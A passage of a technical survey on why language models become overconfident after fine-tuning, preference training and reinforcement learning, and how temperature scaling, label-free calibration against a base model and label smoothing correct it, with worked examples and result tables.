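Huang, Lu and Zeng compared open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The tuned versions were visibly overconfident, although their developers had used different data. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for four model families. The tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an average ECE of 23.68 percent across the MMLU subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 21.23 percent on medical exam questions.

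The pattern persists in more recent models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence and counted the wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.95:

| Model | Accuracy (%), base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
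| Mistral 7B | 52.3 → 41.6 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9 → 37.9 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 → 45.6 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7 → 47.6 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0 → 43.4 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

Lower accuracy can explain perhaps a third of the rise in the tuned models' ECE. Their accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points while their ECE rose by 0.24 to 0.36, so the rest of the rise must come from higher confidence. Sampling several answers didn't expose the errors well. When Huang, Li and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that tuned models had confidently got wrong, the models repeated the same false answer in 68 percent of cases.

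Comparisons like these can't separate the effect of the model's new weights from that of the chat format, because the tuned models received their questions in a chat template and the base models didn't. Huang, Li and colleagues also gave three tuned models the plain prompts used for the base models. For Mistral 7B, the base model made 63 confident errors, and the tuned model made 1,630 with the template and 864 without it. The corresponding counts were 18, 637 and 108 for Llama 3 8B, and 92, 924 and 378 for Qwen3 8B. Both the weights and the template clearly matter. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85 percent for Llama, so the counts don't support Huang, Li and colleagues' conclusion that the weights account for most of the effect.

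Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found one way the chat format contributes to overconfidence. Models were up to 26 percent more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer came from the user. The comparison is clean because neither the model nor the answer changed.

### Why fine-tuning can hurt although it uses cross-entropy

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss as pretraining, so the damage to calibration must come from something else. Fine-tuning sets are small and developers often train on them more than once, which again creates the conditions for logits to grow. The model is also trained to write helpful replies but tested on something different, such as the probability it assigns to the letter B, and good calibration on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

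Huang, Lu and Zeng propose that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse. They rely on a theorem in which less diverse features raise an upper limit on the calibration error for unfamiliar data. A higher limit allows a larger error but doesn't guarantee one, so the theorem shows only that the explanation is possible.

In their own training runs, calibration depended heavily on the data and the model. After ordinary fine-tuning on three different instruction sets, Llama 3 8B had an ECE on MMLU of 0.113, 0.050 or 0.038, while Gemma 2 2B had about 0.35 with all three. The Gemma result is hard to reconcile with their argument that small models with large vocabularies can't easily become overconfident. Such a model computes its logits from a short internal vector, which limits how far one token can stand out from the rest. Yet Gemma 2 2B, with a vocabulary of 256,000, was the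 worst calibrated. They attribute this partly to a cap on Gemma's logits, which is puzzling, because a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

Supervised fine-tuning can also improve calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on 500 questions, with the right option as the only target. The ECE of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 16.78 to 5.96 percent on common-sense questions, and it also fell on a second set of questions that the model had not trained on. They started from the released model, which was already very overconfident and seems to have been post-trained. The loss applied to the same token whose confidence they later measured, which probably explains why their result differs from that of Huang, Lu and Zeng.

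### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The later stages of post-training replace cross-entropy with objectives that have no minimum at the true probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β × m), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

The margin m measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one since DPO began, and β is a constant. If people always prefer the same reply, the loss keeps falling as m grows, just as cross-entropy does on a memorised token. Unlike with cross-entropy, fresh data don't necessarily help, because even with unlimited pairs the best margin depends on how often people prefer one reply to the other, which isn't the same as how often that reply is right.

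Several comparisons suggest that calibration worsens in the training that follows supervised fine-tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues examined three versions of Mistral 7B from one line of development. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was clearly not. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made its calibration worse.

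The best causal evidence on margins comes from Huang, Li and colleagues, who added an upper limit on the margin to the DPO loss. In training runs of several epochs, the limit reduced Mistral 7B's confident errors by up to 35 percent compared with standard DPO. Growing margins therefore cause some of the overconfidence, but most of the confident errors remained with the limit in place.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now common for mathematics and programming, gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that, among questions the model can't tell apart, the answer is A in 60 percent of cases and B in 40 percent. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

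0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Suppose a model assigns probability q to its best guess, which is correct 60% of the time. The reward is highest at q = 1, whereas cross-entropy would be lowest at q = 0.6. A model trained on this reward earns the most by always giving its best guess, so its probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty. More data would not change this, because the reward would still be highest at q = 1.

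A reward for correctness alone is the same however a model divides its probability among correct outputs, so nothing in it discourages the model from putting all its probability on one of them. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) overstate this by claiming that any optimal model must do so. When they trained Qwen3 8B with this kind of reward, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The overconfident part of its ECE rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the training improved its reasoning. *RL-ARC* (2026) also describes high confidence in wrong answers after training on correctness alone.

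Yaldiz and colleagues found less change, because their models were already extremely overconfident. Reinforcement learning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on common-sense questions only from 16.78 to 14.80 percent, and they attribute the drop mainly to higher accuracy. They also offer an explanation for the overconfidence that has little to do with the reward. These models reason in writing before they answer, and once a model has written that the answer must be B, the next token is almost certain to be B, however doubtful the reasoning was. The probability of that token therefore measures how faithfully the model copies its own conclusion. Their supervised models answered without reasoning, so the confidence scores of the two methods partly measure different things.

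Reinforcement learning can make a model's confidence more useful at one point in an answer but misleading at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one Qwen2.5 model on the same mathematics problems with different methods. Before the reasoning began, the original model was more confident on a problem it would solve than on one it wouldn't in 59 percent of pairs. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 32 percent, which is worse than chance. Yet when they sampled many complete solutions and took a vote among only the most confident tenth, the accuracy of the copy trained with reinforcement learning rose from 57.4 to 62.8 percent, while that of the copy trained with supervised fine-tuning fell from 59.8 to 54.4 percent. These tests measure how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, so a model could do well on them and still be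 overconfident.

Evaluation also encourages overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know" always favours guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to choose models that answer every question. This explains why models seldom answer "I don't know", but a model that guesses and gives its guess a probability of 0.3 may still be perfectly calibrated.

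## Rescaling a trained model with a temperature

The easiest remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which leaves the trained model as it is and divides all its logits by one number, the temperature T. This often removes most of the calibration error without any retraining, so a new training method is worth the extra effort only if it does better than the ordinary model with a well-chosen T.

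### Fitting the temperature

1. Set aside labelled data that the model has not trained on and that resemble the data it will meet in use.
2. Run the model over these data once and store the logits and the right token at each position.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy.
4. In use, divide every logit by this T before the softmax.

The ECE of the rescaled model should come from a further test set, since T already suits the data used to choose it.

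Step 3 is easy because the cross-entropy has a single minimum as a function of 1/T (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). Guo and colleagues found it in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. Log-probabilities give the same result as logits, so the method also works when a model's provider reveals only log-probabilities.

The earlier model's logits for "big", "large", "great" and "tall" had grown to 12, 8, 4 and 0. Its confidence in "big" was 0.982, although translators chose "big" 80 percent of the time and "large" 20 percent. On new sentences, cross-entropy is lowest at T = 2.25, where it falls from 0.818 to 0.540 and the confidence falls to 0.83. The confidence is still 3 points too high because the same T also affects the probabilities of the other three words. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative, proposed by Clarté and others in 2023, that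 chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy. In this example, T = 2.5 reduces the signed gap between them to zero.

Fitting T minimises the same loss that made the model overconfident, but a single parameter can hardly overfit the held-out data. The fit can still fail when the held-out set is very small. If the model gets every prediction in that set right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and rescaling makes the model completely confident in every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1 in such cases.

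Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer image classifier from 16.53 to 1.26 percent. Matrix scaling computes each new logit from all the old ones, which meant fitting about 10,000 parameters for this classifier, and it raised the ECE from 16.53 to 25.49 percent. Temperature scaling also lowered the ECE on three of four text-classification tasks and barely changed it on the fourth, where it was already below 1 percent. None of these models generated text.

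### Why the output can change when the top token doesn't

Since a temperature keeps the logits in the same order, it never changes the output of greedy decoding. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits always preserves the top prediction. (Adding the same amount to every logit would too, but the softmax ignores it.)

Beam search can still choose a different output. Kumar and Sarawagi show why calibration matters here with a model that should write "That's awesome". It gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, when the correct values are 0.7 and 0.3. The second step is already calibrated, with 0.6 for "awesome" after "That's" and 0.91 for "ok" after "It's". The last column below, added to their example, applies T = 0.5 at both steps and assumes only two candidates at each.

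| Output | Original model | First step corrected | T = 0.5 at both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's ok | 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 | 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273 | 0.308 × 0.990 = 0.305 |
| That's awesome | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.360 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.420 | 0.692 × 0.692 = 0.479 |

Greedy decoding produces "That's awesome" in all three cases. Beam search with a width of 2 produces "It's ok" with the original model, because that output has the higher product, and "That's awesome" in the other two cases. The order of the products can change because the softmax renormalizes the probabilities at every step, and how much this changes a token's probability depends on the other tokens at that step. Using a single T also raises the probability of "ok" from 0.91 to 0.99, although 0.91 was right.

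Rescaling step by step can also make sampled output more predictable when the temperature rises. In Mattei and Loureiro's toy model, the first token has two almost equally likely values. After one of them, the second token is also split almost evenly between two values, and after the other it is nearly certain. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first token more likely to take the value that leaves the second nearly certain, so the output as a whole becomes slightly more predictable.

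Chorowski and Jaitly tested how temperature affects beam search in their speech recogniser, without retraining it. They set T to 0.5 and to several values from 1 to 4. Greedy decoding made the same errors at every temperature, because temperature does not change which token is most probable. Beam search found better transcripts as T rose, but at high temperatures it tended to leave words out and cut transcripts short. They therefore had to allow the end token only when its probability was close to that of the most probable token.

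The truncation occurs because the search scores a transcript by summing its log-probabilities. A transcript of 100 characters, each with confidence 0.99, scores −1.0. If a higher temperature lowers each confidence to 0.90, the score falls to −10.5. An empty transcript needs only an end token, so even if that token has a probability of 0.001, the empty transcript scores −6.9 and ranks above the full one. The experiment shows that less extreme probabilities can help the search, but Chorowski and Jaitly didn't measure calibration, so the best T for beam search need not be the best-calibrated one. Changing the temperature did not further improve a network they had trained with label smoothing.

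### A temperature that varies from token to token

Kumar and Sarawagi had found that translation models were badly calibrated on the end token and often worse where attention was spread out. A single T can't respond to either problem, so they let the correction depend on the situation:

- For the end token only, they add log σ(w₁(c − w₂)) to its log-probability, where σ is the function 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and c is the coverage, the share of source words that have received enough attention so far. With w₁ positive, this makes an early ending less likely while much of the source remains untranslated.
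- They then multiply each token's log-probability by its own 1/T, the product of two numbers. One small network computes the first from the attention entropy, and another computes the second from the token's log-probability.

They fitted w₁, w₂ and the networks by minimising cross-entropy, as in ordinary temperature scaling. Since different tokens at the same step can get different temperatures, this method can change the top token. The calibration figures are weighted ECEs in percent, and the BLEU scores are for a beam width of 10:

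| Model | ECE: original, one T, variable T | BLEU: original, one T, variable T |
|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 9.8, 3.8, 3.5 | 26.2, 26.0, 26.6 |
| English–German, 4 layers | 4.8, 2.7, 2.4 | 26.8, 26.7, 26.8 |
| English–German, 8 layers | 5.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 27.6, 27.4, 27.5 |
| German–English, GNMT | 3.3, 2.3, 2.2 | 29.6, 29.6, 29.9 |
| German–English, NMT | 3.5, 2.2, 2.0 | 28.8, 28.7, 29.0 |
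| English–German, Transformer | 2.9, 5.4, 1.7 | 27.9, 28.1, 28.1 |

For the five older models, a single temperature T achieved nearly all of the improvement in calibration. The variable temperature raised BLEU by up to 0.4, whereas a single T slightly lowered it for four of the six models. Most of these BLEU differences are small enough to be noise.

The Transformer is the exception, since a single T made its calibration much worse. A likely reason is that half of the data used to fit T came from the training set. Kumar and Sarawagi mixed the two sources to avoid fitting T too closely to one kind of text. But a model is usually more accurate on sentences it has trained on, so the best T for them is too low for new ones. The variable temperature did well even though it was fitted to the same data.

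The correction also reduced the loss of quality with wider beams. When Kumar and Sarawagi widened the beam from 10 to 80, the English–Vietnamese model lost 0.7 BLEU before the correction and 0.4 after it. When they widened the Transformer's beam from 4 to 12, it lost 1.2 BLEU before the correction and 0.4 after it. The loss shrank in five of the six models and grew slightly in the eight-layer one. This supports their view that miscalibration partly causes the drop, though some of the benefit may come from discouraging early endings. They also measured the loss on the development set, which had supplied half of the data used to fit the correction.

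### Calibrating a tuned language model without labels

Labelled answers are expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo and colleagues' method, DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), avoids them by using a tuned model's pretrained version as the reference. The method depends on pretrained models being better calibrated than tuned ones, which *BaseCal* (2026) also reports for free-form answers in three model families.

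Both models answer the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions, and the program keeps only the questions on which they choose the same option. It then finds the T that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ(T))

Here pᵢ is the pretrained model's probability for option i, and qᵢ(T) is the tuned model's at temperature T. Minimising this is the same as minimising cross-entropy with the pretrained model's probabilities as the target. The resulting T applies to all questions, including those on which the models disagree.

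Luo and colleagues exclude cases where the tuned and pretrained models prefer different options, because these cases push T too high. No temperature can change which option the tuned model prefers, so the closest match is often to spread its probability evenly. For example, if the tuned model's logits for four options are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the pretrained model gives the same options probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the fit keeps improving however high T goes.

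*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a single question, this happens exactly when the average logit, weighted by the pretrained model's probabilities, is no higher than the plain average. In the example, the weighted average is 1.0 and the plain average is 1.5. Luo and colleagues state that it happens whenever the pretrained model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options, but that is not quite right. If the pretrained probabilities were instead 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05, B would still have less than a quarter, but the weighted average would be 2.05 and the best T about 2.1.

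DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct over the 57 MMLU subjects from 23.68 to 8.60 percent, while ordinary temperature scaling with labels reached 9.75 percent. The comparison put labels at a disadvantage, because Luo and colleagues fitted a separate T for each subject on MMLU's small validation sets, and a single label is a noisier target than a full set of probabilities. For several other models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the labelled version was slightly better. The differences between the two methods are small compared with the effect of sampling noise. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, or some 250 per subject, so even a calibrated model would have an average ECE of roughly 5 percent or more.

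When the initial calibration error is larger, temperature scaling with labels seems to work better than methods without them. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 10.8 percent for a tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. DACA reduced it to 7.8 percent, and temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 1.5 percent. The paper's new method, which also compares how the two models' predictions develop from layer to layer, reached 2.9 percent without labels.

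The reference can be the pretrained version of a different model. OpenAI has not released a pretrained version of GPT-4o, so the DACA experiment used the pretrained Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 21.23 to 6.99 percent.

Leaving out every question on which the pretrained and tuned models disagree wastes a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, the median disagreement rate was 29 percent on medical questions and 47 percent on mathematics. The method keeps these questions but gives them less weight when the tuned model's answer is implausible under the pretrained model or other pretrained models. Across 12 tuned models, its mean ECE on medical questions was 5.07 percent, compared with 6.65 percent for DACA.

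### What one temperature cannot fix

A single temperature T can't fix a model that is overconfident on some tokens and underconfident on others, because any change to T that helps one group makes the other worse.

Choosing the right temperature for each token is hard, though. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) covers a way to speed up generation, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. The paper reports that an ideal temperature for each token would bring the small model's probabilities much closer to the large model's than the best single T for each task does. But networks trained to predict that temperature did no better than the single T, and some did slightly worse.

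A T fitted on one kind of data may also fail on another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four tuned models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted T either on similar questions or on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies:

| Model | ECE without scaling | T from similar questions | T from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
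| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

For two of the four models, the T from Alpaca was worse than no correction. The shift is severe because the subject matter changed and the models had to predict the letter of an option instead of the words of a reply. The experiment can't show which change mattered more. A system that handles several kinds of task should use a separate T for each, or at least have its signed gap checked on each.

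Jin and colleagues propose retraining the model instead, with a method that favours less concentrated probabilities. Retraining on Alpaca calibrated three of the four models better than temperature scaling did, although Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8 to 51.6 percent. When similar questions were available, a single T gave all four models a lower ECE than retraining did.

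## Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training target so that a confidence of 1 no longer gives the lowest loss. It acts during training, whereas temperature scaling corrects a model afterward. Szegedy and colleagues proposed label smoothing in 2016 for an image classifier, and it soon became standard in training translation systems, usually with a rate of α = 0.1.

### The smoothed target

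A one-hot target puts all the probability on the right token. Label smoothing takes away a share α of it and spreads that share evenly over the K tokens of the vocabulary:

qᵢ = (1 − α)yᵢ + α/K

The loss is the cross-entropy with q in place of y:

L = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ = −(1 − α) log p_c − (α/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ

The first term is the ordinary loss, scaled down. The second grows whenever the model gives any token a very small probability. The gradient stays as simple as before:

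∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ

Training on a one-hot target always pushes the correct token's logit up. Label smoothing pushes it up only until the token's probability reaches 1 − α + α/K, and pushes it down above that level.

In the earlier example, the overgrown model's logits for "big", "large", "great" and "tall" were 12, 8, 4 and 0, which gives it a confidence of 0.982 in "big". If "big" is the right token, the gradient on its logit without smoothing is −0.018, so gradient descent keeps raising the logit. With four candidates and α = 0.1, the smoothed target for "big" is 0.925 and the gradient is +0.057, so gradient descent lowers the logit.

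In a realistic vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, α = 0.1 gives the right token a target of 0.900003 and every other token about 0.000003. The model matches this target when the right token's logit exceeds all the others by

ln(1 + (1 − α)K/α) = ln 288,001 ≈ 12.6

A one-hot target has no such finite gap. The smoothed loss also can't fall to zero. Even a model that matches every target exactly has a loss of 1.36 in this example, so training losses at different values of α aren't comparable.

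Notation varies between papers. Some authors divide α among only the K − 1 wrong tokens, which makes no practical difference with a large vocabulary. Others, including Chorowski and Jaitly, state the probability left on the correct token, so their 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.1.

### Matching the rate to the overfitting

Label smoothing deliberately trains a model on target probabilities that differ from the true ones. If translators choose "big" in 60 percent of cases and "large" in 40 percent, a model trained with α = 0.1 on unlimited data would learn to give them probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the whole vocabulary. Such a model is underconfident, with an ECE of about α times its accuracy, or 0.07 if it is right 70 percent of the time. Smoothing therefore improves calibration only by offsetting overconfidence that training would otherwise cause, and α has to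 match the size of that overconfidence.

The overfitted model shows how. Its first choice was right on all of its training sentences but on only 80 percent of new ones. If training makes it match the smoothed target exactly, the results with four candidates are:

| α | Confidence | Accuracy on new sentences | Confidence − accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 1 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.80 | +0.125 |
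| 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, work out the best rate for a network that fits its training labels exactly when some of those labels are wrong. Let a be the share of correct labels and p the probability the network gives to each training label. In the two-class case, if the test labels are all correct, the test loss is

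−a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p)

Suppose there are two classes and a fraction a of the training labels are correct. If the test labels are all correct, the expected loss is lowest when the network gives the training label a probability of p = a, so when 10 percent of the training labels are wrong, smoothing should move 10 percent of the probability to the other class. If the test labels contain the same share of errors, the best p is a² + (1 − a)², the chance that two independently made labels agree. For a = 0.9 that is 0.82, so smoothing should move 18 percent.

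Translation resembles the second case, except that the variation comes from translators' free choice of words instead of errors. Two translators who each write "big" 60 percent of the time and "large" 40 percent agree in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of cases. A model that had learned the 60–40 split would need no smoothing, but a model that had memorised one translator's choice in every context should give that choice a probability of 0.52, which would take far more smoothing than the usual 0.1.

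Real models lie somewhere between these extremes, so it is best to choose α on held-out data, as with temperature, although each value of α requires a new training run. Chen and colleagues' predictions for clean test labels closely matched the losses they measured, but their experiments used small images with artificially corrupted labels. Their theory is more useful for explaining why a best smoothing rate exists than for predicting that rate for a translation system.

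### Moving probability to likelier tokens

Uniform smoothing gives every wrong token the same target probability. After "The house is", the plausible "large" gets a target of 0.000003, as does any unrelated word. The method can therefore correct the model's confidence in its top token while leaving good alternatives with too little probability. Weighted ECE would still include this error because it covers the whole vocabulary.

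Two variants distribute the probability differently:

- **Unigram smoothing** gives each token a share in proportion to its frequency in the training text. If α is 0.05 and a character makes up 10 percent of the text, its target is 0.005 wherever it is wrong.
- **Neighbourhood smoothing**, which Chorowski and Jaitly introduced, gives the probability to nearby tokens in the same transcript. When the right letter is the "u" in "house", it keeps 0.9, while "o" and "s" get 0.036 each and "h" and "e" 0.014 each.

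Speech recognisers often skip a character, so neighbourhood smoothing leaves some probability on the neighbouring characters, which should make it easier for the model to recover. Neither this method nor unigram smoothing takes meaning into account. For example, unigram smoothing gives more probability to "the" than to "large" after "The house is", because "the" is more common.

In 2021, Huang, Luo and colleagues based label smoothing on the model's own mistakes. They ran an existing recogniser over labelled data and counted which characters it confused, separately for each preceding character. For example, their recogniser for text in photographs often misread "C" after "V", but rarely made errors after the digit "3". They then smoothed only the characters that the recogniser often got wrong in a given context, and moved the probability to the characters it had confused with them.

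### The early experiments

Chorowski and Jaitly tested two kinds of smoothing on recordings of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The word error rates are averages of two runs:

| Training target | Without a language model (%) | With a language model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| Unigram, α = 0.05 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Neighbourhood, α = 0.1 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Smoothing removed about a quarter of the errors, which brought a fairly small network close to the 10.5 percent error rate of a much deeper one. The two variants performed about equally well, and the comparison didn't include uniform smoothing. Neighbourhood smoothing also lowered the error rate of greedy decoding by nearly 3 percentage points on the development set. Changing confidence alone doesn't affect greedy decoding, so much of the gain came from better predictions rather than better search.

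The best-known early result in translation comes from Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the Transformer in 2017. Smoothing with α = 0.1 raised their English–German model's BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8, but it also raised perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92. Perplexity rose because smoothing lowers the probability the model gives the right token, a probability that BLEU doesn't measure. If smoothing had only multiplied every right token's probability by 0.9, perplexity would have risen by 11 percent, to 5.19. It rose by only 5 percent, so better predictions probably offset part of the increase.

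Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, asked whether calibration explains the gain in BLEU. They trained the same kind of model with and without smoothing, along with two image classifiers, and compared smoothing with a fitted temperature. The translation model's ECE is for the next token, given the true history:

| Model | ECE with one-hot targets | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE with smoothing |
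|---|---|---|---|
| English–German Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |
| Classifier for CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| Classifier for ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |

Temperature scaling calibrated all three models at least as well as smoothing did. It also raised the translation model's BLEU slightly, but less than smoothing did, so calibration can explain only part of smoothing's gain in BLEU. If calibrated token probabilities are the only goal, fitting a temperature takes less compute than retraining with smoothing. The better reason to use smoothing is that it often improves the output.

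Changing the temperature of the smoothed model made both its calibration and its BLEU worse. The model trained on one-hot targets had better validation cross-entropy at every temperature tested. Smoothing therefore worsens likelihood in a way that adjusting the temperature afterward doesn't fix, so a smoothed model is a poor choice when the likelihood itself matters, as in text compression.

Müller and colleagues also plotted the image classifiers' internal representations. With smoothing, images of the same class formed tight clusters, each about equally far from the others, because matching the target requires the same logit for every wrong class. The clusters retain less information about which classes resemble each other, which makes smoothed networks poor teachers in distillation.

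### More smoothing for confident tokens

Wang and colleagues found that Transformers trained with label smoothing were still overconfident in generated text. Smoothing reduced their overconfidence, but it also made them underconfident on more of the other tokens.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed graduated label smoothing, in which α depends on the token:

1. Train a model with ordinary label smoothing.
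2. Use it to compute a confidence for every token in the training set.
3. Train a new model with α = 0.3 for tokens whose confidence is above 0.7, α = 0 for those below 0.3, and α = 0.1 for the rest.

They compared three English–German models, all with dropout. The ECE is for generated text with a beam width of 10:

| Smoothing | ECE (%) | Overconfident tokens (%) | Underconfident tokens (%) | BLEU, beam 10 | BLEU, beam 100 |
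|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.75 | 52.3 | 10.1 | 27.52 | 26.93 |
| Ordinary | 14.26 | 39.7 | 14.1 | 27.65 | 27.68 |
| Graduated | 5.07 | 29.1 | 31.6 | 27.76 | 28.07 |

Graduated smoothing cut the calibration error by almost two thirds, but the share of underconfident tokens more than doubled. Calibration improved mainly at confidences between 0.4 and 0.8.

Some of the improvement may come from stronger smoothing overall rather than from the gradation. Sequence models give most of their tokens a high confidence, so the average α in the third row was probably well above 0.1. Wang and colleagues did not report a model with a uniform rate of 0.2 or 0.3, which would have separated the two effects.

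The BLEU differences at beam width 10 are small. With the wider beam, the unsmoothed model lost 0.59 BLEU, while both smoothed models maintained their quality. This is consistent with Kumar and Sarawagi's view that miscalibration contributes to the drop in quality with wider beams.

### Long outputs

Label smoothing that works well for single tokens can make the probability of a whole output too low, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. If a speech recogniser fits its smoothed targets at α = 0.1, even a fully correct 20-token transcript gets a probability of only about 0.9²⁰, or 0.12.

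The Mandarin speech recogniser described earlier became severely underconfident about whole transcripts in this way, and so did four recognisers for text in photographs. The ECE of those four was between 3.1 and 3.7 percent without smoothing and between 18.4 and 19.3 percent with it.

As a remedy, Huang, Luo and colleagues adjust the rate to the length L of each training sequence:

α = 1 − (1 − α′)^(1/L)

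A fully matched sequence then has a confidence of 1 − α′, whatever its length. For α′ = 0.1 and 20 tokens, the smoothing rate per token is 0.005. Combining this method with context-aware smoothing lowered the speech recogniser's ECE from 14.89 percent without smoothing to 7.00 percent, and raised the share of perfect transcripts from 62.0 to 63.8 percent. Temperature scaling calibrated the recogniser better, with an ECE of 3.01 percent, but left the share of perfect transcripts unchanged. On text in photographs, context-aware smoothing gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for one recogniser and a higher ECE for the other three.

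In translation, smoothing also biases beam search towards short outputs. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, start from the model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly. It gives a token with true probability q about (1 − α)q, so a translation of n tokens has the log-probability

Σ log q + n log(1 − α)

For α = 0.1, each token lowers a translation's log-probability by an extra 0.105. A 20-token translation must therefore be 2.9 times as probable as a 10-token one before this penalty to score the same. The end token always has a probability of at least α/K, even at the first step. With a vocabulary of K = 32,000, an empty translation therefore scores higher than any translation of 121 tokens or more.

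The bias is easy to undo if the model has fitted its targets. The program subtracts a constant δ from every probability, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one:

p′ᵢ = max(pᵢ − δ, 0) / Σⱼ max(pⱼ − δ, 0)

In theory the right δ is α/K. Greedy decoding is unaffected because the order of the tokens stays the same. Liang and colleagues tried the correction on four language pairs, with α = 0.1. These are the BLEU scores at a beam width of 200:

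| From English to | One-hot | Smoothed | Smoothed, δ = 0.1/K | Smoothed, δ = 100/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| German | 38.2 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| French | 35.5 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | 24.8 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 26.5 |

Smoothing lowered BLEU by about a point for German and Chinese. The correction helped in all four cases, and the smoothed model's translations were indeed shorter than the unsmoothed model's. But the best results came from a δ a thousand times the theoretical value, so discarding improbable tokens in general must account for much of the benefit. At the more usual beam width of 4, smoothing raised BLEU for three of the four languages, and the correction changed it by at most 0.3.

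Wang and colleagues found the opposite for English–German translation, where smoothing protected quality at a beam width of 100. Liang and colleagues used a wider beam and no length normalisation, which may explain the difference. Dividing scores by length makes the extra penalty per token the same for every candidate, which largely removes the length bias.

They also repeated Ott and colleagues' check on sets of translations. For English–German, the reference was among the 200 beam search outputs in 13.6 percent of cases. The smoothed model gave these outputs a total probability of 0.031, while the unsmoothed model gave its own 200 a total of 0.097. The shortfall per token again compounds, so smoothing made the model far more underconfident about whole translations, although Müller and colleagues had found that it improved calibration for single tokens. With δ = 10/K, the total rose to 0.121,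 which is closer to the true frequency than the unsmoothed model's total.

### A little probability for every token

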